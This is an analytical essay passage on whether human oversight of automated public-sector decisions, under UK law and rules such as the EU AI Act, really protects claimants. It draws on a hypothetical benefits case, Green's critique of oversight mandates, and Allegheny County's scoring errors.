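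Article 22 is also lenient towards the plain summary, because the summary contains no answer to adopt and the official has to draw a conclusion from it. But suppose the file also contained a letter from the brother explaining the debt, and the summary left it out. After considering the summary, the official would conclude in good faith that the payments were income. A person would have made the decision, but on evidence that software had selected. A court that asked only who reached the conclusion would miss this problem. The ICO's draft comes closer to addressing it by requiring officials to consider the relevant data behind the output. Reading the summary alone may therefore not be enough.

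### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse, because they give agencies false confidence to adopt flawed tools and let agencies and vendors blame officials for the errors. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight, 23 of them laws or proposed laws, and found that they are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, despite experimental evidence to the contrary.

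Under British law, this could happen even when everyone follows the rules. If an official is meaningfully involved in stopping the mother's income support, the decision is not solely automated and the four safeguards in the 2025 Act do not apply. She may have other rights, since LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that automated processing outside those provisions is often subject to different review and transparency duties. But the agency has an incentive to overstate the official's role. Its description is hard to take on trust because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

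Before an agency could use a tool, Green would require a written justification for using it and evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve both. Green thinks an agency should not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or doesn't suit the decision, even with an official in charge.

A reasonable reply to Green is that imperfect oversight still catches some errors that nothing else would, as it did with Allegheny County's faulty scores. Public approval of a tool can't reveal that a particular summary has left out a letter, so someone has to examine the individual claim. Green accepts part of this and does not propose abandoning human oversight or leaving decisions to algorithms.

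The reply justifies having an official but not using a poor tool, since even Allegheny's staff did not catch all of the errors. Green's criticism is strongest against rules that remove other protections when an official is involved. It is weaker against Canada's directive or the AI Act, which require an agency to assess or manage the tool's risks whether or not an official makes the final decision. Even under those rules, Green's main demand can go unmet, because an agency can appoint a trained official with full authority to override the tool and never measure whether that official catches the tool's mistakes.
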